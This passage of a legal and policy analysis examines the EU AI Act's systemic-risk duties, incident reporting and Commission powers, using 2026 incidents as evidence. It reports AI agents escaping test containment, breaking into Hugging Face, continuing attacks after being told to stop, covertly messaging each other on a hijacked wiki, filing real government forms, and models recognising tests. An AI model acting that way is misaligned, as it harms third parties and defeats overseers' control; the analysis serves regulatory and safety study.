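Other models besides Mythos 5 also showed a gap between their answers and their actions. Six of the seven models in this comparison, including two from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap in just three models, all from Anthropic.

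A questionnaire about right and wrong is easy to run, but it could mislead a provider assessing its own model. Mythos 5 would have passed much of such a questionnaire while failing the task that mattered.

The replay is limited because the people under attack were simulated, and a model that recognised this might have behaved differently on the real internet. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of these results because it recognised the simulation too often. They also suspect that Claude Opus 5.5 behaved well partly because it noticed that it might be in a test. They still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in a simulation as important evidence, because the original incident involved real people and some models describe their surroundings as simulated even in ordinary use.

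#### Faulty models or faulty containment?

Several critics think people have drawn the wrong lesson from the summer of 2026. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the UN panel treated the OpenAI incident mainly as a defect in the model when the company had failed to oversee its own test. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, argues that self-serving hype about rogue AI steers regulators towards the wrong fixes. The software developer Simon Willison was not at all surprised by AISI's results, because AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled the filters that normally block hacking.

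They have a good case. All these incidents happened in hacking tests, where the model's task was to attack something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use and says its new live monitors reliably catch it. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who has audited systems inside nuclear plants, told Booth that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed, because the agents could connect to a service for downloading software. Nuclear plant operators, by contrast, often physically disconnect critical systems.

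But poor containment explains only how the agents got out, not why Mythos 5 kept attacking after it had seen evidence that its targets were real, or why it sometimes ignored an explicit instruction to stop. Better isolation also can't fully solve the problem for products that need internet access to be useful. The critics are right that these incidents were preventable, but the models' behaviour is still evidence about what could happen where people take too little care.

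The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI takes a more balanced position than its critics suggest. In its brief of 21 September 2026 on the OpenAI incident, the panel treats neglect of basic cybersecurity as the default interpretation, but says a graver concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal their actions. It gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control, but refuses to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable.

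This restraint is appropriate, but the brief adds less independent support than readers might expect from a UN document. The panel relied on the companies' disclosures, METR's six-day investigation and wider research. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, also helped write the Code and sits on the EU's scientific panel, so the agreement between these bodies partly reflects one expert's views.

### Cyber offence

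Evidence of capability is strongest here. In May 2026, AISI tested a version of Claude Mythos Preview on two simulated networks that require a long sequence of steps to break into. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that the model completed the first network in six of ten attempts and the second in three of ten. No model had completed the second network before. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 60%. But one success is enough to show that the model can complete the network.

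A simulated network is an imperfect substitute for a company with alarms and security staff. The summer's incidents partly address this limitation, because Hugging Face was a real company with real defences. They are therefore better evidence about hacking ability than about most forms of loss of control. Anthropic rates Mythos 5 as far better than Claude Opus 4.8 at tasks such as developing exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but only modestly better than Mythos Preview.

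Counts of newly discovered software flaws are harder to interpret, because both defenders and attackers can use AI to find them. If the number of known flaws doubled in a year, from 50,000 to 100,000, and attackers still exploited 1% of them, the number exploited would rise from 500 to 1,000.

The stable share would sound reassuring, but the number of exploited flaws would double too:

First year: 50,000 flaws × 1% = 500 exploited

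Second year: 100,000 flaws × 1% = 1,000 exploited

On the other hand, the share would probably rise if AI mainly benefited attackers. Many of the people who use AI to find flaws want to fix them, and publishing a flaw is usually part of getting it fixed. Such figures also wouldn't show whether the attackers had used AI themselves, because the attackers might just have had a longer list of published flaws to choose from.

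There is more direct evidence for deliberate misuse. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work, and the group succeeded in a small number of cases. As Claude's developer, Anthropic has a commercial interest in looking vigilant but little reason to invent an embarrassing failure of its safeguards.

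This campaign fits the Code's description of large-scale, sophisticated attacks, at least in the number of targets. None of this evidence shows that a model has enabled attackers to shut down a hospital network or a power grid. A provider assessing that worst case still has to extrapolate from attacks that used models against less critical targets.

### Harmful manipulation

Researchers have shown that models are persuasive, but it is much less clear that anyone has used one to distort the beliefs of a large population. In a typical experiment, people state their opinion on an issue, talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then state their opinion again.

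A change in people's answers is only modest evidence of harm. They can tell a researcher they have changed their minds without meaning it, and a real change may fade within weeks. The Code's definition also requires more than effective persuasion.

A chatbot that hides its purpose is more worrying than one that argues openly, because people who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them can weigh its arguments, check its facts or end the conversation. An open conversation can still be manipulative, for example if the chatbot makes up statistics, but openly changing someone's mind with accurate arguments is not manipulation.

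Even a small covert effect could matter if it reached many voters. Suppose 40% of a country's voters use the same chatbot, and its owner secretly has it argue for one side of a referendum. If support among those voters moved by one percentage point, the overall result would move by about 0.4 points, which could decide only a very close vote. The calculation also assumes that users discuss the referendum with the chatbot, that the effect lasts until they vote, and that nobody exposes the scheme for months. The last assumption is probably the weakest, since a journalist could compare the chatbot's answers with those of rival chatbots.

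In persuasion experiments, researchers set the chatbot up to persuade, so the results are evidence of capability. They don't show how often models manipulate people without such instructions, or how often governments and companies have tried to use them to do so. The UN panel's preliminary report partly addresses the second question. According to The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science*, people already use AI to generate misinformation. But there is much better evidence that people publish such misinformation than that it changes anyone's mind.

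### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons

No publicly known attack with such a weapon appears to have depended on help from a general-purpose model. The evidence therefore consists of tests and expert judgement, mostly about biology and chemistry. There is less public evidence on radiological and nuclear weapons, where an attacker would also have to obtain materials that governments guard closely.

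Companies have become steadily less confident that their models are safe in this respect. In May 2025, shortly before the drafters finished the Code, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical knowledge make such weapons. A year later, it treated Mythos 5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons. It judged that the model fell short of its threshold for helping to create new ones, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

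That is an informed opinion from people with full access to the model, but it does not measure how much better an attacker would do with the model. Measuring this requires a controlled trial in which some people work with a model and others work without one.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Over several weeks, the participants attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resembled parts of the work needed to produce a virus. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance.

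This is evidence against the idea that the models of mid-2025 could turn a beginner into a competent virologist. It is weaker evidence that they gave no help at all, because so few people in either group succeeded. With about 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, the uncertainty in the difference is roughly:

standard error ≈ √(0.052 × 0.948 / 77 + 0.066 × 0.934 / 76) ≈ 0.038

95% interval ≈ −1.4 ± 1.96 × 3.8 points ≈ −9 to +6 points

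At the upper end of that interval, a beginner with AI would succeed almost twice as often as one without it. The approximation is crude for such small numbers, but it would clearly take a larger trial to rule out a meaningful effect.

Some gaps would remain even in a trial with thousands of participants. Researchers can't ethically have people make a real weapon, so they must use safe substitutes and assume that the skills carry over. A volunteer who gives up after a frustrating month is also a poor stand-in for a group with money, patience and a trained biologist. Anthropic is most worried about well-resourced attackers, and a study of novices can't show whether that worry is justified. Companies had also replaced the tested models by the time Hong and colleagues published their results in 2026, and Mythos 5 is more recent still.

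A provider would be overstating the evidence if it relied on this trial to declare a late-2026 model safe, as would a critic who cited Anthropic's opinion as proof that an attack is coming.

### From mid-2025 to December 2026

The table below places each risk in one of three categories. Hypothetical risks rest on conjecture without scientific support, roughly the kind that the court in *Pfizer* ruled out as a basis for action. For plausible but uncertain risks, there is real evidence of capability or behaviour, but not of the harm the Code describes. For documented risks, that harm has already happened to real people or institutions.

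None of the four harms was purely hypothetical even in mid-2025, although the nuclear part of the weapons risk came close. Only cyber offence has changed category since then. The case for taking loss of control seriously has become much stronger, but the incidents of 2026 were brief and contained compared with people losing the ability to shut a model down.

| Risk | Date | Placement | Strongest objection |
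|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Mid-2025 | Plausible but uncertain | The evidence came from artificial laboratory tests, and some experts considered the danger implausible. |
| Loss of control | December 2026 | Plausible but uncertain | OpenAI's agents evaded its restrictions for weeks and broke into another company, so the harm has already happened. |
| Cyber offence | Mid-2025 | Plausible but uncertain | Criminals were already using models to write scam messages and malicious code. |
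| Cyber offence | December 2026 | Documented | The known cases did limited damage, and none of them disabled critical infrastructure. |
| Harmful manipulation | Mid-2025 | Plausible but uncertain | People were already spreading AI-generated misinformation. |
| Harmful manipulation | December 2026 | Plausible but uncertain | A chatbot can hold millions of conversations at once, so even a small effect on each user could decide a close vote. |
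| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Mid-2025 | Plausible but uncertain | Companies relied mostly on written tests and planning exercises, which are poor evidence of success in a laboratory. |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | December 2026 | Plausible but uncertain | No known attack has depended on a model, and the trial with novices found no significant benefit. |

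## Do the duties apply before a model is released?

Most of the agents in OpenAI's runaway hacking test used a model that the company never released. If the duties in Article 55 begin only at release, they can't prevent harm during training, testing or internal use, and the most alarming incidents of 2026 happened in tests. The Act's wording supports starting the duties either before release or at release.

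### The exclusions for research and testing

The current text of *Article 2* contains two relevant exclusions. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to that activity, and "testing in real world conditions" is not exempt.

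Article 2(6) can exempt a model permanently. A university that trains a model only to study how networks learn grammar never has to comply with the Act, as long as it uses the model for nothing else. A company testing its next chatbot is developing a product, so it has to rely on Article 2(8), which exempts the testing only until release. Recital 25 calls such work "product-oriented research" and adds that a company must comply once a system that results from it is on the market.

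The research exclusion is narrower than many scientists assume. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that lawmakers overlooked that researchers often publish code and models with their papers, on sites like GitHub and Hugging Face, and may be liable under the Act for doing so. A doctoral student who uploads a small model could therefore have duties that a company keeping a far more dangerous model to itself might not.

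The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) creates a further obstacle because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. In Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), Zhang Ying combines this with two other definitions. A provider is someone who places a model on the market, and placing it on the market means supplying it for the first time for distribution or use in the EU. Until a company does that, there is arguably no general-purpose model in the legal sense and no provider subject to the duties. Zhang sees this as a structural gap in a law designed for finished models.

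Zhang's argument is harder to answer than the one from Article 2(8), because it doesn't depend on whether a particular activity counts as testing.

### The case for an earlier start

Article 55 covers risks from a model's development, which a company can do little about once development is over. Recital 114 also calls for evaluations, "in particular" before a model first reaches the market, and for appropriate measures throughout its lifecycle. The law firm Freshfields reads recitals 114 and 115 as requiring both risk assessment and cybersecurity for the whole lifecycle.

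Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, as quoted by the trade publication PPC Land, a model's lifecycle begins "at the start of the large pre-training run", the long first phase in which the model learns from most of its data. The duty to notify the Commission can also begin before training ends, which suggests that the Act covers unreleased models.

The guidelines treat everything the provider later does to the model as part of the same lifecycle. If a company releases a model and then trains a much stronger version from the same base, the guidelines count the stronger version as the same model, which is already on the market. The company would struggle to argue that its tests of the new version come before market placement. It would have a better argument if it had started with a new pre-training run. For companies that update their models every few months, much of what they call pre-release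 testing may therefore legally take place after release.

The Code of Practice is clearer than the Act on this question. Signatories must complete at least one full risk assessment before placing a model on the market. During development they also run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, for example whenever training has used a certain amount of compute. Measure 4.2 lets them continue developing or using a model only if its risks are acceptable. A signatory can therefore depart from the Code long before release, although the Code can't extend the Act's duties.

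These texts are easier to reconcile if release makes the earlier work compulsory. A company that wants to release a model in September must evaluate it over the summer, and the Commission can take action in September if the company hasn't done so. Article 2(8) keeps its purpose, because the Act regulates the summer's tests only in connection with the release. This is probably the best reading of the Act as it stands.

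Under this reading, though, a company that abandons the model in August has no Article 55 duties for it, however badly it ran the tests. A careful company might decide not to release a model that breaks out of its test environment, so the reading offers the least protection against some of the most dangerous models.

### The two models in the Hugging Face break-in

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) links two models to the break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, and the legal position may differ between them.

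The case against the Commission is strong for the unreleased model. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the Irish firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews report, reports that he also called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service.

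An anonymous Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act "in the testing phase". But the official argued that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, which has customers in the EU. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, similarly told MLex (2026) that the Act can't be read as creating "a regulatory black hole" once an experimental agent starts operating in the real world. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, is less sure that the current text is enough and wants the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption. Lagodinsky says the Act would need updating if the exemption were that broad.

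The comparison with a virus is a good argument for regulating such tests, but it doesn't fit the Act's definitions very well. To place a model on the market, a company has to supply it to somebody. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's systems without permission, but OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face. The official treats an effect on the market as if it were a supply to the market.

The exception for real-world testing doesn't clearly apply either. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. An accidental escape hardly fits that definition. The Commission could reply that a test with a working internet connection was never confined to a laboratory, whatever the company intended. That reply is more convincing for Anthropic's misconfigured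 tests than for OpenAI's, in which the agents had to get around the isolation.

Uuk's argument has more support in the text if it is only that the exclusion ended. Article 2(8) excludes testing from the Act, and breaking into a stranger's servers was not part of the test, so the exclusion may have ended when the agents got out. But the Commission would still have to show that Article 55 applied to the unreleased model, and the end of the exclusion would not be enough to establish that.

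GPT-5.6 Sol could be a much easier case. If OpenAI had already placed it on the EU market, Article 2(8) would offer little protection, because it covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. OpenAI would have had to assess the risks of using Sol, including in its own hacking tests with some safeguards switched off. Given recital 110, it would struggle to argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Its best defence would be that Sol powered only a small share of the agents.

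The Commission seems to be considering an argument of this kind. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This argument doesn't require the Commission to claim that a model is placed on the market when it escapes. But it works properly only for a model that the company had already released or went on to release, so the Commission would need to establish when each model involved, including Anthropic's, was tested and released.

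### When a company uses its own model

A company can also use an unreleased model for everyday work, such as writing software. Internal use may last much longer than a test and give the model access to more of the company's systems.

The Commission told MLex that internal use, including the tests at OpenAI and Anthropic, might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident individually. Lagodinsky replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

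Recital 97 gives the Commission some support. It exempts a company's own model from the duties if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others, and if people's rights are not affected. But it adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations.

A developer's engineers might spend six months using an unreleased model to write and check most of the code behind the company's public chatbot. The Commission would then have a reasonable case that the duties apply, because that work is arguably essential to a service that Europeans use. Its case would be weaker for a two-week hacking test that contributes nothing to a product.

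The developer could still object that it has not supplied the model on the EU market if only its staff in California use it. Europeans receive the chatbot, but they never use the model that wrote its code. The recital's last remark doesn't fully resolve this objection, because "relevant obligations" could mean only those that apply after a model is placed on the market. A recital also can't override the definition in Article 3(63), and recital 97 repeats the exclusion for pre-market research.

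### Incidents that are not serious enough

The duty to report serious incidents has a second limit, which also applies to released models. Article 3(49), quoted in DLA Piper (2025), covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death, serious harm or another listed consequence, so the harm must have happened. An agent that gets into a hospital's network and leaves without touching anything has probably not caused a serious incident, even if it could have shut down the intensive care unit.

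Lawmakers appear to have chosen this limit deliberately. The Commission's 2021 proposal also covered incidents that "might have led or might lead" to such harm, but the final Act does not. Reporting therefore differs from risk assessment, for which foreseeable harm is enough.

Hannes Bastians and Herbosch argue that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. The Act's definition of a serious incident makes both claims plausible. The breach at Hugging Face went well beyond a worrying test result. The easiest consequence to prove might be a violation of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, because the definition doesn't require the violation to be serious. For instance, if the agents reached personal data that EU law protects, the Commission might not need to put a value on the damage.

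An incident without a comparable victim is harder to fit into the definition. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, and the department processed none of them. Had this happened on a European government's website, Article 3(49) would probably not have required a report. The incident is still useful to know about when assessing loss of control, because the model left its test and acted on a real authority's website without anyone telling it to.

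#### The German wiki

Another OpenAI incident is a borderline case. The company's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring of 2026 and used it for two months to pass messages to each other in about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that nothing was stolen and that nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September, calling it a case of misalignment.

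OpenAI nevertheless sent the Commission an incident report. It's unclear which obligation the company thought it was fulfilling. A Commission spokesperson refused to say when the report arrived, so outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI reported "without undue delay", as Article 55 requires. OpenAI may simply have been cautious. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that, according to the Commission, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company in doubt loses less by filing.

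#### Deadlines and near misses

The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Each period starts when the company learns that its model was involved. OpenAI took about a week after the attack of 11 July to work out what was happening, so its five days would have run until roughly 23 July. Under this rule, a company that monitors its models badly has more time after an incident to report it.

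The Code doesn't require separate reports about near misses, so it sets no deadline for them. A provider that reports a serious incident should include related patterns it has detected, such as the number of near misses. If it has had 50 near misses and no serious incident, it has nothing to report under the Code's reporting rules. As part of its own work, it should still consider near misses when it identifies risks, and they can be a reason to reassess its safety framework.

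Airlines and pilots report near-collisions because accidents are too rare for the industry to learn enough about their causes from accidents alone. AI developers are in a similar position but have much less experience of accidents.

#### OpenAI's notification of the break-in

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. But California officials said the incident didn't meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*.

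OpenAI's notification is only weak evidence that the Act covers unreleased models. OpenAI could have reported because of GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had signed the Code, or because Hugging Face had already disclosed the breach on 16 July and silence would have looked bad. A company's decision to report also doesn't determine what the Act means.

GovAI criticises the EU's rules for not requiring an independent investigation after an incident. METR's short investigation was voluntary. So even when an incident is clearly reportable, the AI Office may start with little more than the company's own explanation of what went wrong.

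### What a court or new guidelines would have to settle

The systemic-risk duties require a provider to look for potential harm before it releases a model and to decide whether the risk is acceptable. But these duties become clearly enforceable only once the model is on the market, and the duty to report incidents arises later, after harm has occurred.

The Commission could narrow the uncertainty with new guidelines. It would have to decide whether an unreleased version of a released model counts as part of the same model for every duty, and how much of the pre-training run the two must share. It would also need a test for internal use that companies can apply in advance, because if it judged each incident individually, they could not know their duties until something went wrong. The test might depend on how long the use lasts and whether a public product relies on it.

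The hardest question is whether Article 55 can apply to a model that nobody has supplied to anyone, and guidelines could not settle it. The Court of Justice would have to weigh the definitions, which favour Scannell, against the purpose of the duties, which favours the Commission. The Court often gives purpose great weight, but it would find it difficult to disregard Article 3(63)'s exclusion for pre-market research. If OpenAI had used only its unreleased model in the test, it would probably have the better legal argument.

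The words "leads to" in Article 3(49) exclude near misses. To cover them, the EU would have to amend the article, perhaps by restoring the wording it dropped from the 2021 proposal.

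## What must the Commission show before it can order a company to act?

The Commission can ask for documents, test the model itself, order changes and impose fines without waiting for a company to report an incident. It needs very little evidence to ask questions and much more to order a safeguard, but the Act's wording doesn't set a steadily higher standard for each harsher measure.

### Asking for information

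Under Article 91 of the AI Act (European Commission consolidated text), the Commission can request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". It doesn't have to suspect a breach or a danger. Under *Recital 162*, the AI Office can also investigate on its own initiative, without waiting for a complaint.

A request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider can contest the stated purpose. In *HeidelbergCement* (C-247/14 P), a 2016 competition case, the Court of Justice annulled a demand for information from a cement maker because the Commission's explanation was too vague and generic. The AI Office could easily justify asking how a company isolates its test environments,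 but it would have trouble justifying a demand for every email its engineers sent in a year.

The Commission doesn't have to show harm to request information under Article 91, so it can also ask about near misses, which companies don't have to report as serious incidents. If the AI Office asks for a list of break-ins, the company has to include those that did no damage.

### Testing the model

The AI Office can evaluate a model after consulting the AI Board. According to the European Commission's text of Article 92, the Office can do so to check compliance if the answers to its information requests are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model in the systemic-risk class to investigate systemic risks, without asking for documents first. A qualified alert can prompt such an investigation but isn't required.

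If a company sends only sparse documentation, the Commission can't conclude that its model is dangerous, but it can examine the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, allows the Commission to demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the company can't see which tests the Office is running, which would make it harder to prepare a model for them.

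The Commission can hire independent experts for this work, including members of the scientific panel. It must consider any contracts the experts have had with providers over at least the previous 12 months, and the provider can object to an expert it considers biased or unqualified.

### Three kinds of order

Article 93 gives the Commission a power to "request" measures. A provider that ignores such a request can be fined, so in practice it is an order. The European Commission's text allows three kinds, each only "where necessary and appropriate":

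- measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover the baseline duties and the EU representatives of foreign providers;
- measures to mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has led to a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk to the EU;
- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55. On the plain wording, if a provider has never had its model adversarially tested, the Commission can't use that power to order the testing. It can fine the provider for breaching Article 55, or evaluate the model itself and order mitigation if the results are bad enough. Lawmakers may have left Article 55 out on purpose, so that the Commission could not order safeguards as a compliance measure without first testing the model. But the result is odd, because the Commission can more easily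 order a provider to improve its summary of training data than to test whether its model would help someone make nerve agents.

#### What a "serious and substantiated concern" adds to suspicion

The scientific panel can raise an alert when it has "reason to suspect" a concrete risk, whatever the source of its information. But the Commission can order mitigation only if the concern comes from an evaluation under Article 92, so a newspaper report, an alert or a company's own account of an incident is not enough by itself.

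The AI Office may be unable to evaluate the unreleased model that ran most of the agents in the Hugging Face break-in, because OpenAI has deactivated it. Even if the Act covers the model, the Office could evaluate it only if OpenAI kept the weights and ran it again. The Office also needs enough people to run evaluations. The unit that Stan described in July was small, although the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies, according to Fortune (2026). A shortage of testers could limit the Commission's ability to order safeguards as much as the legal threshold does.

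"Substantiated" presumably means the Commission can support its concern with results that others can check. "Serious" could describe how strong the concern is or how bad the harm would be. Both should probably count, as they do in the Act's definition of risk.

The threshold is still well below proof of harm. SpringLex's *Article 93 Power to request measures* inserts the Act's definition of systemic risk into the article, and that definition includes effects that are only "reasonably foreseeable". Suppose the AI Office repeats a hacking test 100 times and the model attacks a simulated bystander in 30 of them. Although nobody has been hurt, the Office has a measured result, and if it can explain how such attacks could spread across the EU, it should be able to order the provider to fix the problem.

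Now suppose the Office runs the test 50 times and sees no attack. A model that attacks bystanders in 1% of runs would produce that reassuring result more often than not:

probability of no attack in 50 runs = 0.99^50 ≈ 61%

A provider that follows the Code has to allow for this uncertainty in its safety margin when it decides whether to release the model. But the Commission can't order a safeguard based on uncertainty alone, because the evaluation has to give rise to a substantiated concern, and here it hasn't.

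The EU regulation on products made with forced labour uses similar words for a weaker power. There, a "substantiated concern" only obliges an authority to open an investigation, as Better Regulation's *Article 18 Investigations* (2024) shows. The authority has to establish a violation before it can ban the product. Under the AI Act, a substantiated concern is enough for an order if it is serious and comes out of a completed evaluation.

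The closest standard in the case law on precaution is the "solid and convincing evidence" that the Commission needed in *Bayer*. Unlike pesticide law, Article 93 doesn't shift the burden of proof to the company once the Commission has met that standard. A provider will want to challenge the Commission's tests, for example by showing that the released product's safeguards already block the behaviour, but it doesn't have to prove that its model is safe.

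#### Does the same threshold apply to withdrawal?

In the text of Article 93, the words "serious and substantiated concern" apply only to mitigation. Restriction, withdrawal and recall need only be necessary and appropriate, with no mention of an evaluation. Read literally, the Commission needs less evidence to order a model off the market than to order mitigation, such as a better filter. Recital 164, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy, has the same gap, because it links mitigation to "identified systemic risks" and then mentions withdrawal without any such condition.

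The difference is fairly well justified, because the power to withdraw a model also covers ordinary general-purpose models, which carry no systemic risk in the legal sense. The Commission might want to restrict such a model if its provider refused for years to write any documentation, and a threshold based on systemic risk would make that impossible.

This reason doesn't help the Commission when it wants to withdraw a dangerous model. A court would ask why a milder measure wouldn't work, and the Commission could hardly answer without evidence at least as good as it needs for mitigation. The Commission would also have to compare the consequences, which it failed to do in the fipronil case, and it would have to be especially careful with a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

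AI Office director Lucilla Sioli has described restriction as a measure for "extreme cases", according to Agence Europe. That is a sensible policy, but Article 93 contains no such limit, and a later director could take a different view.

### Urgent measures

The July regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage, for example to health, and the Commission must have made a "prima facie finding of an infringement". This means that the evidence points to a breach at first sight, before the provider has fully answered it.

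To impose an interim measure, the Commission needs signs that a model is dangerous and that its provider has broken the law. It could not impose one on a provider that had done everything Article 55 requires, even if the provider's model turned out to be dangerous in a way nobody had foreseen. The Commission would have to use Article 93 instead.

The legal basis for this power looks shaky. The regulation rests on Articles 92(6) and 101(6) of the Act, which let the Commission set "detailed arrangements" for evaluations and for proceedings that may end in a fine. A provider could argue that keeping a model off the market is too drastic to count as a "detailed arrangement". The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it restrict a model, but it did not cite Article 93 as a basis for the regulation.

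### Fines

To fine a provider under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently infringed the Act or failed to answer an information request properly, give access to a model or comply with a measure ordered under Article 93. None of these grounds requires harm. The Commission can fine a company for never testing its model, even if the model is harmless, or for lying to the AI Office, even without any evidence about the model.

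The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, that limit is 15% of turnover. The fine must still be proportionate, and the Commission must take into account any commitments the company made under a code of practice.

Timing could be a serious obstacle in the cases from summer 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11 July, before the fines in Article 101 began to apply on 2 August. Article 55 was already in force, but EU law generally forbids penalties for conduct that carried none at the time. The Commission could still look for a breach that continued into August, such as an uncorrected risk assessment, so it may need to prove more about what the company did after the attack than about the attack itself.

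### The provider's rights

Before requesting documents, access or measures, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider, but the provider has no right to one. If, during a dialogue about measures, the provider offers commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

Article 93 lets the Commission make a company's commitments binding without showing a serious and substantiated concern. A company might accept a safeguard on fairly weak evidence to avoid a long dispute, and the Commission wouldn't need to evaluate the model. This is quick, but it doesn't establish how dangerous the model was. The Commission can reopen closed proceedings if the company breaks its commitments or gave misleading information, or if the systemic risk changes significantly.

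Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* explains that providers also have the procedural rights in the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance. Under *Article 18 Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019), an authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. It must give the company at least 10 working days to respond before it acts, unless the matter is too urgent. These are real safeguards, but 10 working days is a short time to repeat a complicated test.

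A provider facing a fine has more procedural rights than one facing an order to act. The Commission must send it preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, and give it access to the file. The Commission normally has five years to impose a fine, or ten at most if its investigation restarts that period, not counting any time the case spends in court. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

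Article 93 sets no expiry date for an order and doesn't require the Commission to review it when better evidence arrives, even though the Commission should do so with a precautionary measure under EU law.

### All the standards together

| Step | What somebody must show | Who produces the evidence | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presumption by compute (Article 51) | Training compute above 10^25 FLOP | Provider, including for any rebuttal | Without a convincing rebuttal, the model stays in the class |
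| Designation (Articles 51 and 52) | Capabilities or impact equivalent to the most advanced models | Commission | No designation |
| Risk assessment (Article 55) | Which "possible" systemic risks the model carries, and how large they are | Provider | Provider breaches its duty; under the Code, it can't go ahead |
| Incident report (Article 55) | A serious incident that has already caused harm | Provider | No duty to report |
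| Qualified alert (Article 90) | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk or that the model belongs in the class | Scientific panel | No alert, but the Commission can act alone |
| Information request (Article 91) | That the information is "necessary" to assess compliance | Commission justifies the request; provider supplies the answers | Provider risks a fine and an evaluation |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Insufficient answers, or a systemic risk to investigate | Commission tests; provider gives access | Provider that refuses access risks a fine |
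| Order to comply (Article 93) | That measures under Articles 53 and 54 are "necessary and appropriate" | Commission | No order |
| Order to mitigate (Article 93) | "Serious and substantiated concern" from an evaluation | Commission | No order |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93) | "Necessary and appropriate"; for a dangerous model, probably at least as much as for mitigation | Commission | Model stays on the market |
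| Interim measure (2026 regulation) | Urgent risk of serious damage and a prima facie infringement | Commission | No interim measure |
| Fine (Article 101) | An intentional or negligent infringement | Commission | No fine |

### The requests of 2026

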